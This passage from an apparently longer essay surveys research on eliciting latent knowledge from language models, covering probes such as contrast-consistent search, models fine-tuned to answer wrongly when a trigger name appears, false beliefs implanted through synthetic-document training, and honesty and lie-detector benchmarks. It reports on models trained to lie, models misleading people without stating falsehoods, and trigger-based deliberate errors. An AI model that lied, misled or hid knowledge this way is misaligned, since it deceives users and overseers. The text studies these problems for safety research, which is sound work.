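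But Marsili, drawing on Benton, gives a counterexample in which the listener can't become any more wrong. Kermit is certain there are cookies in a jar, and he knows Elmo is certain there are none. If Kermit tells Elmo the jar has no cookies, he is plainly lying, but Elmo's credence doesn't change. The same thing happens when a human simulator tells the owner that her camera is live after flawless footage has already convinced her of it.

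## What experiments on hidden knowledge measure

Researchers need evidence of what happens inside a model, as well as what it says, to decide whether a reporter is hiding something or has made a mistake. Since 2022, many have looked for this evidence in language models. They often train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property, such as whether a sentence is true, from the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Their papers use "knowledge", "belief" and "truth" so loosely that readers can rarely tell from a title what the experiment measured. What the experimenters counted as the right answer is a better guide. A probe scored against the facts loses points when it correctly reads a model's false belief.

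A property is *decodable* if a probe can recover it from the model's activations, but the model may not use it. To show that it does, researchers have to change something in the model and see whether its behaviour changes too.

### Looking for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find what a model "knows" without giving the probe any correct answers. They thought a model's representation of truth must be logically consistent, and that few other features would be.

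Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The model processes both. Burns and colleagues then subtract the average activations for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply read the last word. The probe gives the "Yes" text a probability p⁺ of being true and the "No" text a probability p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to make this loss small:

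(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25. But 0.1 and 0.9 also have a loss of 0.01, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions, though they describe a way to choose between the two without labels in principle.

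"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common sense. The averages below exclude one model that had already been trained on most of the datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across wordings of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 62.8% | 6.9 points |
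| The model's own answers, adjusted so that it gives each answer equally often | 67.2% | 6.1 points |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 points |
| A probe trained on the right answers | 83.7% | 2.4 points |

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, hoping the model would carry on answering wrongly even if it "knew" better. This barely affected most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

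This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it appears, because Burns and colleagues found that the model behaved in much the same way when the questions at the start had correct answers. The unfamiliar text, rather than the wrong answers, may have confused the model. If so, the model wasn't necessarily giving answers it took to be false, even though the right answer could still be decoded when its output was wrong.

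In all these tests, the correct label is the dataset's answer. If a model firmly believed something false and CCS read that belief perfectly, this would count as an error by CCS. CCS also leaves the model unchanged, so it tests only whether the answer can be decoded from the model. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that CCS requires the model to be able to judge whether a text is true and to be actively doing so, and that it isn't clear when this happens.

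### Other features that look like truth

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS and a probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on labelled statements. They used Meta's LLaMA 30b, according to their post *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. Both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gives negation as an example.

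Negation is a useful test because it can reveal a bad probe even when nobody knows the answer. Suppose a probe marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. The probe is probably detecting something other than truth, such as how often the two names occur together, although the model might believe a contradiction. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that even if language models have beliefs, these methods are unlikely to find them, because a feature can be consistent without representing truth.

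Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a strong version of this point for CCS. A probe can use any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. If the probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The probe therefore achieves the lowest possible CCS loss even when h has nothing to do with truth.

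A second theorem shows that any probe can be turned into any other yes-or-no classifier by replacing both of the probe's probabilities with 1 minus themselves on each question where the two disagree. The loss stays the same, provided one first corrects a slight bias towards low probabilities in the original formula. These proofs show that a low loss is no evidence of having found knowledge, though they don't show that training will find these arbitrary classifiers, or that probes as simple as those used in practice could express them.

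Farquhar and colleagues then tested the method by giving film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two simpler methods that also work without labels did no better than chance at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The simpler methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

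A more realistic version replaced the random word with a randomly chosen opinion from an imaginary expert called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was favourable. In a third version, the prompt showed Alice classifying other texts by topic and deliberately mislabelling those about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. It didn't include her answer for the text being tested. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give for new texts about companies, though they did well on other topics. Those probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

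This is much like the worry in the post about a reporter that passes on the security guard's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist in more sophisticated methods, since anyone's beliefs are fairly consistent and representing many people's beliefs helps a model predict internet text. They caution that the probe in the Alice experiment may track her opinion, or may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" matches one earlier in the prompt.

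A probe trained on the right answers worked well in all of these experiments, so the information about the reviews was still there. The difficulty was picking it out without labels. Adding labels creates another problem, because people can label what is true but have no established way to label what the model knows. Farquhar and colleagues say they mainly care that something in a model's weights causes it to predict successfully, and that they want access to it. This is close to ARC's idea of predictive use, but the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, like those by Burns and colleagues, test only what a probe can decode.

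### Models trained to make mistakes

There is better evidence of hidden knowledge in the "quirky" models that Mallen and colleagues made. Using twelve datasets they built, they fine-tuned (further trained) existing language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. If such a model answers a question correctly without Bob's name and wrongly with it, it can evidently work out the right answer. Researchers can then test whether a probe finds that answer while the model is giving the wrong one.

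Mallen and colleagues measured this using *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The AUROC of the model's own output falls when Bob's name appears, and they calculated how much of that drop a probe recovered. Their best probe, a standard classifier trained with labels on pairs of contrasting texts, recovered 89%. On questions harder than those in its training data, it recovered 75%.

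As an invented example, if the output had an AUROC of 0.95 in truthful contexts and 0.15 in Bob's, the probe would reach about 0.86 in Bob's contexts, or 0.75 if the questions were harder. The harder case is closer to what ELK requires, since developers can only label questions that people find relatively easy. Mallen and colleagues could still score the probe on the harder questions because they knew the answers.

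This experiment again uses the truth as the correct label. If a quirky model had a false belief that affected its answers with or without Bob's name, a probe that read the belief correctly would be marked wrong. The experiment does add a reason to think that the model can work out the answer, at least for questions it gets right in truthful contexts.

Whether the model uses the right answer in Bob's contexts may depend on the kind of mistake it has learned to make. If it has learned to add one to every correct sum, it probably needs the correct sum to produce the wrong one, and changing its representation of the correct sum should change its wrong answer. But if it has learned to call every statement containing a certain word true, it can do so without assessing the statement. A probe might recover the right answer in either case, so recovering it doesn't show that the model used it.

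Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect unusual activity inside the model without trying to find the right answer. Their method flagged untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95. Such an alarm would be useful to the owner of a SmartVault, but it wouldn't tell her whether the diamond was safe.

Later researchers have reused this approach. *MechELK* (2026) tests a method for extracting latent knowledge, partly on quirky models, and defines success as the share of answers that match the truth. EleutherAI has tried another method on the same models. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to reveal what the model has learned, so that the model reports on its own internal states without an outside probe.

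Others have asked whether there is a single representation of truth to find. Burns and colleagues had encouraging results, since CCS averaged 71.8% across datasets after training only on Amazon reviews. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports a less encouraging result, that the directions in activation space separating right answers from wrong ones in different tasks are nearly at right angles. If so, the direction a probe finds for one task reveals almost nothing about the direction for another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also compares directions, and measures the AUROC of a probe trained on one task and tested on another. Both measures concern decodability, and neither would show whether a probe failed to transfer because it was a bad probe or because the model was wrong about the new subject.

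### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman and colleagues proposed a definition in 2025 that makes the role of truth explicit. For each question, they take a set of candidate answers, some right and some wrong, and score each one using information from the model. The model's knowledge of the answer is the proportion of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer scores higher:

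K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

For example, suppose the question is when Galle found Neptune. The right candidates are "1846" and "September 1846", and the wrong ones are "1844", "1851" and "1864". That makes six pairs of one right and one wrong candidate. If the model's only mistake is to rank "1851" above "1846", then K is 5/6, or about 0.83.

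The scores can come from the probability that the model would produce each answer, or from a probe on its activations. If the probe's scores give a higher K, the model has *hidden knowledge* by this definition, because its activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than its output does.

Like ARC's test, the definition compares answers with each other, and it doesn't require the model to believe the right one. A model could rank "1846" above every wrong candidate but give it a probability of only 0.1. Knowledge in this sense is also factive by construction, because calculating K requires knowing which candidates are right.

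Such a score would show some signs of a false belief. A model that was guessing would have a K of about 0.5. A model convinced of a wrong date might rank that date above every right answer, and if it ranked all the wrong candidates above the right ones, K would be 0. But the definition treats low values as a lack of knowledge and doesn't identify what the model believes instead. When the scores come from a probe, K also doesn't measure whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

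### Implanting false beliefs

Unlike these experiments, Slocum, Minder and colleagues' *Believe It or Not* (2025) tried to give models false beliefs and then checked what a probe found. The researchers used 24 false claims, for instance that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and measured how deeply the models believed them.

They compared three ways of implanting a claim: asserting it in the prompt as persuasively as possible, editing the parts of the network associated with the fact, and *synthetic document finetuning*. For the third, they trained the model on 40,000 AI-written documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The AI-written documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, came from an imaginary world in which the claim was true. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, another of Meta's models.

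Slocum and colleagues first tested whether the model applied the claim to other tasks. They asked the cake model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and document training both changed such answers widely, while editing the network mostly failed to. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law also changed its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

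The researchers then challenged the models by telling each one that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and by having a second AI argue against the claim over four turns. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt often abandoned it. Models trained on documents usually kept it, and some tried to persuade the other AI that it was true. Asking a model to think for longer made almost no difference. One model recalled the common advice of 350°F and considered it, but still chose 450°F.

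*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests combining the two methods by training a model on documents that agree with whatever facts appear in its prompt. This worked better than prompting alone, but the model still abandoned the resulting beliefs under repeated argument.

Slocum and colleagues then trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted claims. After document training, the probe marked most of the false claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The exceptions were mainly the most absurd claims. A truth probe therefore tends to track what a model believes, even when the belief is false.

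This is what one would expect of a probe for belief. But the probe gave much the same readings when the false claim was only in the prompt, even though the model soon abandoned the claim under questioning. So the probe can't distinguish a claim the model firmly holds from one it is only going along with for now.

Slocum and colleagues ran a harder test of whether any probe of this simple kind could tell the implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, then combined these claims with 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 and tested them on the remaining one. The results depended on how plausible the claim was to begin with.

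| Kind of false claim | Example of the kind | Did the probe detect claims implanted with documents? |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| An earlier event that the training data contradict | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | In two cases out of five |
| A subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
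| An obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

Even where the probe succeeded, the model may have believed the claim. Slocum and colleagues warn that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief". The documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe could have picked up traces of that. One of the probes did rely partly on features for how normal a text was and for hypothetical scenarios.

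In these experiments, the correct label is the claim the researchers implanted, so they are trying to detect a false belief. Slocum and colleagues changed what the model had learned and observed the effects on its oven software and budgets. This is some evidence that the model uses the claim, which decodability alone would not show. But the probes only read the activations, and nobody altered the direction the probe had found to see whether the oven software would change back.

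The cake model is also a real example of how asking for knowledge differs from asking for belief. If it tells someone to bake at 450°F, it is honest but wrong, and the answer would lose marks on a test scored against the truth. If it said 350°F because people expect that answer, it would be dishonest under the belief version of ELK but would pass ARC's test.

Some models are harder to classify. The one with the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text containing it. One could say that the model knew the right law without fully believing it, like Kate with her date. Slocum and colleagues avoid having to classify such models by treating the depth of a belief as a matter of degree.

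### Comparing statements with beliefs

A benchmark called MASK, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates honesty from accuracy without looking inside the model. It compares what a model states under pressure with what it says when researchers ask about its belief separately. Accuracy depends on whether the belief is true, and honesty depends on whether the statement agrees with the belief. For the temperature at which people usually bake cakes, there are four simple cases:

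| Belief given when asked separately | Statement under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350°F | 350°F | Yes | Yes |
| 350°F | 450°F | Yes | No |
| 450°F | 450°F | No | Yes |
| 450°F | 350°F | No | No |

The last row is Ibbieta's case, in which someone says something true while trying to mislead. A test that only checked the final statement against the facts would give this case full marks and penalise the honest mistake in the row above.

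MASK therefore identifies a false belief, provided the model reveals it when asked. But MASK relies on the model's own statements to determine what it believes. A human simulator would tell the SmartVault's owner that her camera was live whether or not she applied any pressure, so MASK would classify it as honest. The benchmark can detect a model that changes its answer under pressure, but some other evidence of the model's beliefs is needed to detect one that never gives the true answer.

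Testing a lie detector properly requires models that believe the opposite of what they say. *Did you lie?* finds that most existing models trained to lie don't verifiably hold that contrary belief, so it trains 13 new ones and looks for it in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The detectors worked better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie, but every detector based on activations or on the probabilities of the model's words did much worse on models trained to lie.

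This identifies lies better than checking whether the statement is false, but it depends on the chain of thought reflecting what the model believes. The results also suggest that success with models that lie on request is weak evidence of success with models that learned to lie in training, which is the case that worries people most.

Some deception involves no false statements. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some of the three open models it tested reliably misled people this way. Mary did the same when she answered a question about her ex-boyfriend by mentioning his illness. A probe that only detects whether the model represents its own statement as false would miss this deception, even if the model knows what it has left out.

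### Inferring a belief from behaviour

MASK assumes a model has beliefs that researchers can elicit. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether that assumption helps predict what models do. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding which patients to test for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for three probability judgments and 13 decisions, such as whether to vote a player out or accept a bet at certain odds.

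If a model has a belief about whether a certain player is the werewolf, all of these responses should reflect it. Smolin and Wilder represent the belief as a single number z between 0 and 1. They assume that the stated probability equals z on average and that the probability of taking a given action follows a simple rule:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β log(z / (1 − z))

Here P is the probability that the model takes the action. α and β are the same for every case but differ from one type of decision to another. Because β must be positive, a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. After estimating α and β, Smolin and Wilder inferred z for a new case from some of the model's responses and used z to predict the others.

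This worked well for the most capable models and much less well for weaker ones. The best models mostly scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Allowing each case two hidden numbers instead of one made no detectable difference. Wording also affected weaker models more. They often needed a stronger belief to act if the prompt described the action as a bet, even when the payoffs implied the same decision.

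Smolin and Wilder then checked how much they could learn by asking the model for a probability. For the best models, this answer alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance they got by inferring z from all the other responses. They measured performance as the improvement over guessing. In a hypothetical case where guessing scores 0.50, all the other responses together score 0.90 and the stated probability alone scores 0.87, the proportion would be 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93%.

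That is good evidence that the stated probabilities of capable models describe how they will act, but not that the probabilities are accurate. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 that an innocent player is the werewolf, votes the player out and bets accordingly. The belief is false, but it predicts the model's behaviour very well. This part of the study uses the model's other responses as the correct labels, which can be checked without knowing who the werewolf is.

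The method therefore measures something much closer to belief than to knowledge, but it can only find a belief that affects the responses. If a model worked out the right answer and kept it out of all 16 responses, z would describe the belief the model acted on. A human simulator could be just as coherent if it always answered as its owner would. Smolin and Wilder also leave open whether any internal state produces the behaviour, so they test neither decodability nor causal use within the network.

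Their method also leaves it unclear whose belief is being measured. They had two of the models reason in writing about a case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So two copies of the same network may believe different things about the same case, and a probe trained on one line of reasoning might detect a different belief after another.

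### When nobody has the answer

ELK matters most for questions that people can't check, and experiments that score answers against the truth have no labels for those questions. Suppose researchers ask a model 1,000 such questions, and a probe disagrees with the model's answer on 200 of them. The disagreements alone don't show that the model has hidden knowledge about those 200, because the researchers can't tell whether the probe is right on 150 and wrong on 50, or the other way round. They also can't tell whether the probe's errors come from misreading the activations or from accurately reading a mistaken belief.

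The usual remedy is to train and test the probe on questions people can answer and hope that it works on the others. The 75% that Mallen and colleagues recovered on harder questions makes this more plausible, but those questions still had known answers. A probe could identify what the model holds true very accurately and still mislead people wherever the model is wrong. Slocum and colleagues give the clearest reason to worry. Probes trained specifically to find falsehoods could not distinguish the most plausible falsehoods they had implanted from genuine knowledge, and the researchers recognised these as errors only because they had implanted them.

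Checking for consistency doesn't solve the problem either. The cake model's oven software, safety advice and budgets could all use 450°F. Someone who didn't know how to bake a cake would find a coherent view that stayed the same under questioning and that a probe classified as true. They might reasonably conclude that the model knew the answer.

Causal experiments could narrow the gap. In *inference-time intervention*, which *Probing and Steering* describes, researchers find the parts of a network where a probe predicts truth best, then shift the activations there along the direction between the average activations for true and false statements. If this changes the model's answers, the direction affects its output, which a probe alone can't show. But a direction representing what most people think might have the same effect. ARC's criterion also requires the feature to improve predictions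 because it correlates with the fact, and a change in the model's answers doesn't establish that.

The SmartVault's predictor would allow a more direct test. Researchers could disable the feature they took to represent tampering and compare the predictor's forecasts with the footage that later arrived. They wouldn't need to know whether anyone had tampered with the camera, because they could see whether the shadow had moved. If the forecasts got worse, the feature must have been tracking something real, though it might have been a floodlight rather than a recording. If the predictor had wrongly predicted recordings that never played, disabling the feature might improve its forecasts.

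This would expose only errors that affect the footage. Once a recording is playing, a theft doesn't change the picture, so the footage couldn't show whether the predictor was right about the theft.
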